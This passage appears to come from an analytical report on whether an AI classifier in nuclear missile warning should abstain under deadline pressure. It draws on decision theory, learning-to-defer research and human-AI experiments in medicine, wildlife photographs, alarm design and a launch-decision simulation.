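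Suppose that a radar is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. The losses are again M = 1 for a missed attack and F = 10 for a false alarm, and the probability of attack, p, is 0.58. Answering "no attack" immediately has an expected loss of 0.58. Waiting and then doing what the radar indicates has an expected loss of 0.42 × 0.1 × 10 from false alarms plus 0.58 × 0.1 × 1 from missed attacks, or 0.48 in total. The reading therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.10, and waiting for it is worthwhile if the delay adds less than that. Montreuil and colleagues set the same condition for buying advice for an expert: the expected reduction in loss must exceed the fee. Their fees are fixed, whereas the loss from delay here would rise with every minute.

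Now suppose p is only 0.3. A positive radar reading would raise it to 0.79, which is still below the 0.91 that justifies answering "attack", so waiting for just one reading can't change the answer. Two positive readings would raise p to 0.97 if the radar's errors are independent, so waiting makes sense if there is time for both. With two readings left, waiting is worthwhile for any p between 0.11 and 0.999. With one left, the range is 0.53 to 0.99, and after the last reading there is no reason to wait. This calculation includes no penalty for delay, so the range narrows only because fewer readings remain.

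Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a more general version for a decision-maker who doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come. Their model includes a penalty for each unit of delay and another for missing the deadline. The best policy still has an upper and a lower limit, but they move towards each other and eventually meet, so the decision-maker should accept weaker evidence as time passes. In their simulations, the limits met sooner when the deadline was less predictable. Frazier and Yu predict that people who are less sure how much time they have will answer earlier and less accurately. A president whose advisers disagree about whether three or 15 minutes remain would be in that position.

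The proof relies on conditions that may not hold in missile warning. Frazier and Yu assume that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for an error, so missing it is never better than guessing. If the penalty is smaller, the range may widen with time, because it can be better to let time run out. When the default is no attack, running out of time has the same penalty as answering "no attack", so the deadline puts pressure only on a classifier that is leaning towards "attack", which has to report in time for a launch.

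They also assume that the longer the deadline has failed to arrive, the more likely it is to arrive soon. A combined attack could break this assumption by creating two likely times for the deadline, first when submarine missiles hit Washington and later when the ICBMs approach the silos. If the first time passed and communications still worked, the deadline would become less likely for a while, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that weaker evidence should suffice.

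A reading can also take longer than expected. In *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) let the decision-maker abandon a reading once it reaches a set limit. These limits don't change the expected total cost if the decision-maker learns a reading's cost only after getting the result. In a warning centre the cost is time, which passes while the operators wait, so the situation is closer to the study's other case, where the cost builds up before the result arrives. The centre would at least need a rule for when to stop waiting for a radar.

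### Experts who are slow or busy

Much of the work on learning to defer assumes that an expert is always available at a fixed price. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace the fixed price with a queue. Their system defers when the probability that its own answer is right falls below

1 − (cost of deferring)/(cost of a wrong answer).

This is Chow's threshold with a penalty for deferring that depends on how many cases are waiting and how much time is left. When the queue is full, the system can't defer. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but it was essential when they were slower.

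In missile warning, a queue would form when deferral mattered most. A mass attack, or a fault that looked like one, could send hundreds of abstentions at once to the same few duty officers. In June 1980, such a fault put 200 missiles on SAC's screen. Grouping the tracks into one event would help, but the classifier would then have to judge which tracks belong together. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right and that the system learns from their verdicts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption and lets the experts' availability and reliability change over time. Its system still needs feedback on whether the chosen answer was correct. A warning centre can get that feedback for false tracks and test launches but not for nuclear attacks.

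*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of deferral with and without a time limit. It paired a fast model that chose commands in the shooting game Doom with a slower model that reasoned before answering. Bailo first tested them on 600 stored game situations, giving the slow model as much time as it needed. The fast model alone agreed with a rule-based judge 56% of the time. When it deferred to the slow model in the 30% of cases where it was least confident, agreement rose to 75%, close to the 76% it would have reached by deferring only its mistakes. Two other fast models of similar accuracy gained almost nothing by deferring, because their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

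Live play required a decision every half second. The slow model typically wrote about 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, so deferring 30% of the decisions to it was impossible. Bailo instead kept the fast model playing while the slow one worked, and used each finished answer to guide several later decisions. In most versions, the picture a plan was based on was typically nine to 29 seconds old by the time the plan took effect. The models did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games.

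Lateness can't fully explain the failure to reach the exit, because the fast model didn't reach it on its own either. The slow model also kept treating ordinary closed doors as if they needed keys. Another version replaced the slow model with a fixed instruction to explore, given whenever the fast model would have deferred. It covered as much of the map as the best versions with a slow model, so a crude fallback that answers immediately can match a slower one on some measures. It also died about twice as often, though with three games per version that could be chance. The age of the information would matter less for a ballistic missile, because its path is largely predictable after its engines stop, and the greater danger is that the answer misses the deadline.

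### Probabilities and costs that nobody can measure

All of this requires values for p, M and F. Tortorella wrote that Chow's rule is rarely applicable "as it is", because engineers seldom know the probabilities well enough. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the probabilities can't be known exactly in practice, and the costs are usually unknown too. Both sources concern ordinary classification problems, where engineers, unlike the designers of a missile-warning classifier, can collect real examples of each category.

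A classifier's score equals p only if attacks are as common in its training data as in the world. Otherwise somebody has to supply the prior probability, which is the probability of an attack before the detection. Suppose the sensor data are 100 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm. If the prior probability is 1 in 100,000, p is 0.001. If it is 1 in 10, as somebody might judge in a severe crisis, p is 0.92. With c at 0.1 and the same sensor data, the classifier should output "no attack" in the first case and abstain in the second.

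The historical record doesn't determine the prior. None of the 999 possible threats that American officers discussed between 1977 and 1983 was an attack. When an event hasn't occurred in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts its rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. With a prior of 0.3%, p would be 0.23 and the classifier would abstain. But the rule assumes that the next warning is like the previous 999, and a warning during a war with Russia would not be. The factor of 100 is also partly a guess, because the probability of seeing the same data in an attack has to be estimated from tests and simulations.

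In the rule's defence, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the classifier doesn't need the exact value of p, only which of the three ranges it falls in. With equal error costs and c = 0.2, for example, p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision. At c = 0.1 in the missile example, the abstention range is so wide that a rough estimate is often enough. As the deadline approaches and the range narrows, the estimate has to be more precise, and there is less time to improve it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Tuning the "attack" threshold would again depend on simulated attacks.

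The costs are harder still, because people disagree about them for political and moral reasons as well as for lack of data. Someone who trusts the submarines to survive will set M low, while someone who believes that vulnerable silos invite an attack will set it high. F might include a nuclear war that nobody intended. The lower limit, c/M, doesn't contain F, so disagreement about F doesn't affect it. With M = 1 and c = 0.1, raising F from 10 to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 0.1 and moves the upper one from 0.99 to 0.9999. Nobody could show that a classifier was right 9,999 times in 10,000 when it reported an attack. A designer who took F to be that large would in practice build a classifier that either answers "no attack" or abstains.

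*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* avoids using costs and probabilities by limiting how often the classifier may abstain in each category. A command could set the limit for false tracks from routine data and the number of cases its officers can handle, but it would have no data from real attacks on which to base the limit for attacks.

The chance that the fallback answers in time is easier to estimate than p, M or F. A command can time its radars and officers in exercises without agreeing on those three values, as long as the exercises include cases that are hard to judge. If the fallback almost never meets the deadline, abstaining amounts to choosing the default, whatever the three values are.

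## How do people decide after an AI declines to answer?

The formulas in the previous section assigned the fallback a fixed average loss, k, mainly to account for its errors. When the fallback is a person, this assumes that someone who sees an abstention makes the same errors as someone who never had a classifier. Engineers often make the same assumption when they evaluate such systems by collecting people's answers and a model's answers separately, then calculating how well the two would do together. In experiments where people saw the abstention, it changed their answers, though not always for the worse.

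### Clinicians and a model that defers

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination. The clinician rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose whether to give the standard treatment for it.

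The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a model scored each condition from "unlikely" to "likely". Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that would probably mislead them. Before the first case with AI, the second group had to confirm that a deferral was no evidence either way about the patient and that they should make their own assessment.

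Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to withhold in hindsight, by comparing the model's output with diagnoses that several physicians had made from the full records. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and about one in ten of those 28 was correct. No real classifier could identify its own mistakes so well, but this method let them study the clinicians' reaction separately from the quality of the abstention rule. The table gives the results for those 28 scores.

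| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without the condition (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated with the condition (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosed without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Undiagnosed with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

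Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but that change was not statistically significant.

Nearly all of these scores were wrong, so a patient who had the condition usually had a score on the "unlikely" side. Clinicians who saw that score missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw only the deferral missed 42%. The second group acted much as if the deferral meant "unlikely", although they had just confirmed that it didn't. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions.

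The evidence is weaker for diagnosis, the main outcome that Jabbour and colleagues registered before collecting data. Withholding the scores brought diagnostic accuracy back to 62%, almost the same as without AI. Missed diagnoses rose, though they don't mark the rise as significant, and false diagnoses fell by the same amount. If both changes are real, the clinicians could still tell sick patients from healthy ones about as well as before, but wanted more evidence before diagnosing a condition.

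The clinicians all saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost identical in the two AI groups. Where the model was right, missed treatments fell slightly, from 15% to between 11% and 13%. This is some evidence against tiredness, though accurate scores would have helped even tired clinicians.

Most of the effect on treatment came from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. The share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had used one. The groups differed less on diagnosis, with increases of 8 and 5 points. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Length of training by itself made little difference,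 as missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder after a deferral. Their average difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every score shown and 1.27 with some withheld.

### Four ways to announce a deferral

In an earlier experiment, telling people that a model had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Wind and heat can trigger the cameras, so many photographs are empty, and in others the animal is camouflaged or far away. For the test, Bondi and colleagues picked 80 photographs on which the model had deferred and its best guess was right half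 the time.

Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The messages varied in whether they mentioned the deferral and whether they revealed the model's guess. The table shows how often participants were right. The second row is calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Model's guess hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
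| Model's guess shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues think participants took the deferral as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people looked, so this is speculation. The harm from showing the model's guess is easier to explain. When the deferral wasn't mentioned, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The model tended to make mistakes on the photographs that people also found difficult, so participants were least sure of themselves, and most open to influence, when the model was wrong.

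Both experiments suggest that hiding a doubtful prediction is better than showing it. They differ on whether people do better or worse after a deferral than with no message, and one reason may be that their no-message conditions were different. Jabbour's clinicians treated their first three patients before hearing about the model. Bondi's participants had already practised with AI help and saw photographs without a message mixed in with photographs that had one, so they may have assumed that the ones without a message were easy.

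The participants probably also differed in how much more effort they could make. People who sort photographs for a flat fee may have attention to spare, which they can give to the deferred cases. A clinician who is already reading the whole record has less to gain from a deferral. The clinicians also saw the deferral next to scores for other conditions, so they could easily take it to mean that the patient did not have the deferred condition. The camera task had only one question, so no other answer on the screen drew attention away.

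The results may conflict less than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy without separating missed animals from reports of animals that weren't there. If the deferral made people less willing to report an animal, one type of error could have risen while the other fell, partly cancelling out, as happened in the clinicians' diagnoses.

The display partly determines which experiment is the better guide to missile warning. If the classifier assesses one event and abstains on it, the operator's situation resembles the camera task. If it labels most tracks on a crowded screen and leaves a few blank, the situation is closer to the clinical task, and the operator might pass over the blanks.

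### Alarms that mean "possibly"

Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers have studied likelihood alarm systems, a design that falls between answering and abstaining. These systems have at least one level between "all clear" and "alarm" to indicate that something may be wrong. Unlike a bare abstention, this level gives the operator a rough idea of how likely a problem is.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a three-level and a four-level likelihood alarm with an ordinary two-level alarm in a simulated chemical plant. In the experiment, 44 students did sums to order chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that might be faulty. Each system flagged 68 out of 100 containers, and the systems differed only in how they graded them.

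| System | Signal | How often it was right | Signals acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | "Potentially" faulty | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | "Probably" faulty | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | "Potentially" faulty | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The extra levels reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. With the three-level system, participants ignored 40 of the "potentially" signals. At a fault rate of 29%, about 12 of those containers would have been faulty. The four-level system's lowest warning had almost the same effect as the green light. Wiczorek and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with the same task, people acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings in a three-level system, and on about 70% of alarms in a two-level one.

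This behaviour was mostly sensible. Wiczorek and colleagues had told the participants how often each signal was right, and they penalised missed faults and unnecessary repairs equally, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. Participants were therefore right to ignore most of the lower warnings, and their mistake was acting on so many of the two-level alarms. If a false alarm is much worse than a missed attack, a missile warning marked "possible" would justify even less action than the lower warnings in this experiment did.

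The benefit may not extend to other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), three levels of alert about other aircraft were no better than two for student pilots doing a task like flying. But the levels were based on the distance between aircraft, which reflects urgency more than probability.

### Confidence labels and unknown contacts

A system could instead always answer and show how confident it is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a test of this in lie detection, with confidence labels from "indecisive" to "very confident". When a less accurate AI was very confident that someone was lying, people's ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 39.5 points, compared with 22.6 points when it was equally confident that someone was truthful. With a more accurate AI, the differences were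 26.4 and 15.1 points.

We should expect some disagreement with very confident ratings, because a rating near the end of a scale leaves room to disagree in only one direction. That doesn't explain why people resisted accusations of lying more. When the label was "indecisive", their ratings differed from the AI's by six to eight points. The signs of the differences suggest that people leaned more towards "truthful" than the AI did, whichever way it leaned. If officers treat "attack" as a kind of accusation, they might discount even a confident warning and interpret an uncertain one as harmless. But people commonly assume in everyday life that strangers are honest, and officers in a warning centre may not make a similar assumption during a crisis.

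Military identification aids can encourage people to read a missing answer the opposite way, as a sign of danger. An "identification, friend or foe" system sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a valid reply marks the aircraft as friendly. No reply means only "unknown", because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. Yet an operator may easily take it to mean "hostile", because the system is designed to identify friends. A missing answer from the clinical model suggested health because that model was designed to detect disease.

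A missile-warning classifier could be designed to find attacks or, like Northrop Grumman's filter, to dismiss false tracks. Operators may find it reassuring when a classifier designed to find attacks abstains. If the classifier is designed to dismiss false tracks, a track it fails to dismiss may look to them like a missile. No experiment has compared the two designs, but the difference could matter as much as the wording of the abstention flag.

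### What an abstention does to other judgments

The clinicians and the students in the chemical plant had to make a choice, but a NORAD commander can abstain by reporting low confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could also abstain. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI advice answered more questions but were right only 27.5% of the time, about a third of the rate without AI. They were also more confident. Paying for accuracy made them say "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

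A classifier that always answers might therefore make a commander less willing to report low confidence. One that abstains in doubtful cases would at least not give the commander a tempting answer to accept. We don't know whether the commander would then be more willing to report doubt, because the AI in those experiments never abstained.

An abstention may also affect how people treat later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight decisions about personal finance. One group got AI advice every time. On two of the first six decisions, chosen at random, the other group saw "No advice available" instead. Both groups got sound advice on the last two decisions.

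Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, 53.3% of those who had seen the AI abstain switched to its recommendation, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Other people were slightly less likely to switch if they had seen it abstain, but the difference was not significant. The self-rated experts seem to have switched more because they avoided fatigue. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% when it always gave advice, but held steady (61%, then 67%) when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain in switching to a lighter mental burden, but they estimate that this explains only about two of those points.

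Duty officers probably rate their own judgment highly. If the result from the study of financial advice carries over to them, a classifier that sometimes abstains would influence them more when it does report an attack. The advice in that study was always sound, so accepting it could only help or make no difference. A report of attack can be false, and trusting a false one more would do harm.

### From patients to missiles

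Failing to treat a patient resembles failing to report an attack, so if officers reacted as Jabbour's clinicians did, an uncertainty flag would make them report fewer attacks. The size of the reduction depends on what the centre would have used instead. Abstention would help a lot compared with a classifier that wrongly displays "attack", since withholding the wrong scores cut unneeded treatments from 55% to 41%. Compared with having no classifier, abstention did not reduce unneeded treatments and increased missed ones, which in a warning centre would mean more missed attacks and just as many false alarms. Only the fall in false diagnoses, from 28% to 21%, suggests that abstention might also prevent false alarms that people would have raised on their own.

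Attacks are also much rarer than lung disease. In the hospital data that Jabbour and colleagues used to set the model's thresholds, 31% of patients had pneumonia, whereas none of the 999 possible threats in NORAD's counts was an attack. If one warning in 1,000 were real, a change of ten percentage points in the false-alarm rate would affect about 100 of those 1,000 warnings, while the same change in the rate of missed attacks would have a one-in-ten chance of affecting the real one. The clinical experiment gives its clearest evidence about missed diagnoses, but in nearly every case at a warning centre, the only possible error would be a false alarm.

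When a condition is rare in the training data, a deferral can be evidence that the condition is present. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained models on chest X-rays, only 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the models deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mix, a deferral was four to five times as likely for a collapsed lung as for other images. An attack classifier trained on very few examples of attacks might behave similarly. An officer who knew that it did should treat a deferral as weak evidence of attack, enough to raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 200. The clinicians' instruction to treat a deferral as no evidence either way would then be slightly wrong.

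The mix of deferred cases also affects how well people judge them. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". When 90% were smooth, people got 62% of the smooth ones right, compared with 72% when the mix was even. When most were non-smooth, people did worse on the non-smooth ones. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix, so a long run of identical answers made them doubt their judgment. An officer who developed the same doubts after a long run of false alarms would eventually call one an attack.

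That seems unlikely, because officers know that almost every warning is false, while the participants had no feedback or experience from which to learn the proportions. Earlier studies of airport screening and mammography, which Pesenti and colleagues also describe, found that people tend to make the opposite error and overlook targets that make up a tenth or less of what they see. Officers are probably more like the screeners, and so more likely to overlook a real attack than to believe a false warning.

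Training might remove the effect of a deferral, since clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed hardly any more treatments after a deferral than they did without AI. Warning officers also practise far more than clinicians who read one page of instructions. But in real operations the flagged events would all turn out to have harmless explanations, so officers might learn to treat the flag like the lowest warning in the chemical plant. That habit would favour restraint, which would be correct until there was an attack.

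The experiments are weak evidence of how people would decide when the stakes are nuclear. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so the clinicians shifted towards what may be the worse error. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people who see a flag lean towards the safer choice. The clinicians' decisions also affected no patients, and they took part for a $50 gift card. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, as payment for accuracy did in the experiments on saying "I don't know", but might also make them more afraid of missing an attack.

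Participants in these experiments also decided alone. In a warning centre, the sensor operator would see the flag, the commander would hear the operator's report, and the president would hear the commander's confidence assessment. The operator might take the flag to mean "probably nothing" and leave it out of the report, or might pass it on and give the commander a reason for doubt without the sensor data needed to resolve it.

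The clinicians' shift may partly reflect inaction. To treat a condition, they had to select a treatment, so an unsure clinician who selected nothing counted as withholding it. For diagnosis, they had to rate every condition, and misses rose less, by 7 points instead of 11. An unsure officer may also do nothing, but whether that counts as "no attack" depends on the centre's rules for unresolved warnings.

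## Would a flag slow the launch decision or speed it up?

An uncertainty flag would probably slow down the officers who assess a warning, and by doing so it could hurry the leader who has to act on it. The missiles' flight time fixes the last moment at which a launch order is of any use, so

time left for the leader = last useful moment for an order − moment the assessment arrives.

Each minute the flag adds to the assessment leaves the leader one minute less to decide, unless the officers would have spent that minute waiting anyway. On Marsh's figures for an ICBM, the president has 17 minutes if the assessment arrives ten minutes after launch, and 12 if it arrives after 15. If the president gave the order in minute 26 in both cases, the decision would look equally fast to an outside observer, even though the president had five fewer minutes to think in the second case.

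The officers could also call the leader before they finish their assessment, which would give the leader more time but less evidence. Odom made this complaint about the alarm of October 1979.

### What officers might do with a flag

A flag gives an operator a reason to check the warning by calling the sensor site or looking for the same exhaust in another satellite's data. Marsh allowed two minutes for the first conference on the assumption that nobody disagreed. A flag makes disagreement more likely, because officers who doubt the warning can cite it against those who trust the sensor data. Officers may also need time to work out whether the flag marks an ambiguous detection or a novel one, since the two call for different checks. If the rules still require warning to the president to be "unambiguous", as Strategic Command's 2011 instruction did, a commander might hold back a flagged warning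 until someone had resolved it.

A flag could also speed up the launch decision. Officers who have investigated hundreds of flags and found nothing may start skipping the check, especially if it has stalled and the deadline is close. Or they may pass the case upward at once, because they can't resolve it themselves and don't want to be responsible for a delay. Passing a case up can trigger other actions, as on 3 June 1980, when a conference call automatically caused an airborne command post to take off.

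A flag also affects how officers treat the cases without one. They have some reason to doubt every answer from a classifier that always answers, but if it flags the doubtful cases, the other answers look safe and officers may only glance at them. Suppose a classifier assesses 1,000 events and gets 50 wrong. Officers who check all 1,000 and catch half of the errors let 25 through. Now suppose the classifier flags 100 events, including 40 of the 50 it would have got wrong, and officers check only those 100. If they again catch half of the errors they check, they let 20 through, along with the ten that had no flag. That makes 30 errors, five more than before, with a tenth of the checking.

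If they used the saved time to examine the flagged events more closely, and got only a quarter of the 40 wrong, the total would fall to 20. These numbers are invented, but they show that the benefit of a flag can depend on whether time saved on easy cases is spent on hard ones. A hospital can shift time this way by giving a doctor fewer scans to read. Doing so is much harder in missile warning because each launch has its own deadline.

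### AI advice under a time limit

Most experiments on AI help under time pressure use an AI that gives an answer, so they are more informative about unflagged warnings than about flagged ones. One of the more detailed, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), also withheld the AI's advice from some people part of the time. Participants recruited online played doctor to a series of sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%.

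Some participants saw the AI's recommendation alongside the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without AI, and a fourth group never had AI. The first experiment, with 159 participants, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timer for each puzzle counted down from 60 seconds and turned red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

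The table shows the averages. The best medicine scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

| | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Overreliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| AI shown first | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
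| AI shown after own answer | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
| Random mix | 0.70 | 61 | 59% | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

Without a timer, people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering were roughly 15 seconds faster than people without AI, though the group without AI was small and its times varied a lot. With a timer, they were only two seconds faster, because the people without AI sped up by a third without losing accuracy. The AI did make people more accurate under the timer. Under the timer, people who answered first and then considered the AI's recommendation took 15 seconds longer than people working alone. In a warning centre, an independent first judgment would be worth the extra 15 seconds, provided the officers could see the data they needed to make one.

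When people saw the AI's advice first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56% with the timer, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it was gone, which would have made the comparison less clear. So they ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people had timers for a whole 20-minute session or not at all. This time the increase was significant. Among people with timers, those who saw the AI's advice first were faster than the other two AI groups and followed more of its bad advice, though their accuracy was similar. Without timers, the three groups didn't differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance.

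The random mix is the closest match to an abstaining classifier, since the AI gave no advice on about a third of the puzzles. Without timers, when bad advice came first, people in that group followed it more often than people who always saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. Similarly, in the study of financial advice, self-rated experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes abstained. With timers, the scarcity effect was no longer significant, probably because hurried people were already relying heavily on the AI. Abstaining might therefore increase trust in a classifier's answers during routine work, but much less so in a crisis. However, the experiment withheld advice at random, while a real classifier would abstain on doubtful cases, which gives people a better reason to trust its remaining answers.

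Later work mostly supports the idea that time pressure increases reliance, though the effect can be small. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, compared the same 28 participants with and without time pressure. Under pressure, a measure of how far they moved towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as well enough established to use in validating a new measure of reliance, by comparing programmers who had one hour with others who had four. It cites seven studies as robust evidence for the effect, but one of them, by Swaroop and colleagues, didn't find a significant increase in its first experiment.

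Relying more on an automated aid can improve people's performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they complied with it and did as well or better. Nobody can show that a missile-warning classifier is highly reliable at recognising real attacks, so officers couldn't know whether relying on it more would help.

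Some evidence points the other way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns AI for medical emergencies, describes a study in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's. This may be compatible with the other results if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they had first, whether it was the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues suggest a similar explanation based on anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. People under time pressure may stop adjusting even sooner.

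In a warning centre, officers would usually see the computer's label before they had examined the data, so a deadline would make them more likely to accept the classifier's answer whenever it gave one. If the classifier abstained, the first information they saw might be the satellite's "quick look" report of a possible launch, and anchoring on that report would make them more likely to conclude "attack". None of these experiments tested this, and the clinicians who saw a deferral tended in the opposite direction.

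A clearer display helps, but it doesn't make up for a lack of time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made better use of the advice when they had 25 seconds than when they had 12. Showing them more of the basis for the advice improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. An uncertainty flag is a very simple form of this information and is easier to take in than most, but acting on it takes time.

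People also do not necessarily use extra time to check. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to follow the AI more when it was wrong. This result was a trend, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about any study that treats slower decisions as more careful.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

The experiment closest to a president's launch decision is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that involved no AI. It is named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, designed it to study which retaliatory options people consider under stress and uncertainty. They collected data from students at Princeton and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according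 to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project.

*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021) is a journalist's account of a session that began in the Oval Office. A siren went off, and a military officer led Borger down to a situation room. A voice reported that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. Officials thought "with high confidence" that the missiles were heading for the United States, most likely for its ICBM silos, and would kill about two million Americans. Another voice talked over the first about evacuating by helicopter. Borger took several minutes to realise that a president can order someone to turn off the siren.

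A general then pointed to a clock that showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and said that the country would lose its entire ICBM force if the president hadn't decided by the time it reached zero. The military aide laid out three options, none of which was to wait. The smallest strike, on Russian silos and major submarine and bomber bases, would kill 5 to 15 million people. A larger version would kill 10 to 25 million, and the third, which added the Russian leadership and war industries, would kill 30 to 45 million.

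Borger, the participant, asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning. The aides replied that nobody could be sure, and the national security adviser remembered being briefed recently that the warning network had repelled a cyber attack. Borger rejected all three options and ordered that a strike follow only if missiles landed and confirmed the attack, which amounts to riding it out. Borger still had a few minutes left on the countdown, but reports freezing, unable to think of anything else to do.

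Kütt told Borger that most participants had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the introduction to a recorded interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. The accounts don't quite match, since a third is more than "very few". Kütt was speaking while the researchers were still running sessions, and Riles's later figure may count people who delayed, as Borger did, among those who didn't launch.

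Weiner told Borger that participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some chose an option just to get the experience over with. For those people, doubt made the situation more unpleasant but didn't make them take longer to decide. A president who hears that the classifier has abstained could react the same way.

The two-thirds figure doesn't show how much the doubt mattered, because that requires a comparison with people who heard the same warning without the doubt. The doubt in Borger's session was also fairly weak, since the official assessment was "high confidence" and the possibility of a cyber attack came up only in answer to a question. A low-confidence assessment from NORAD, based on a flag, would be much harder to miss. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the research as one experiment and two controlled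 observations, and concludes that the results call into question whether any president would meet basic expectations of rational decision-making. The number of launches alone doesn't establish that, since some participants may have weighed the choice and decided that retaliation was right.

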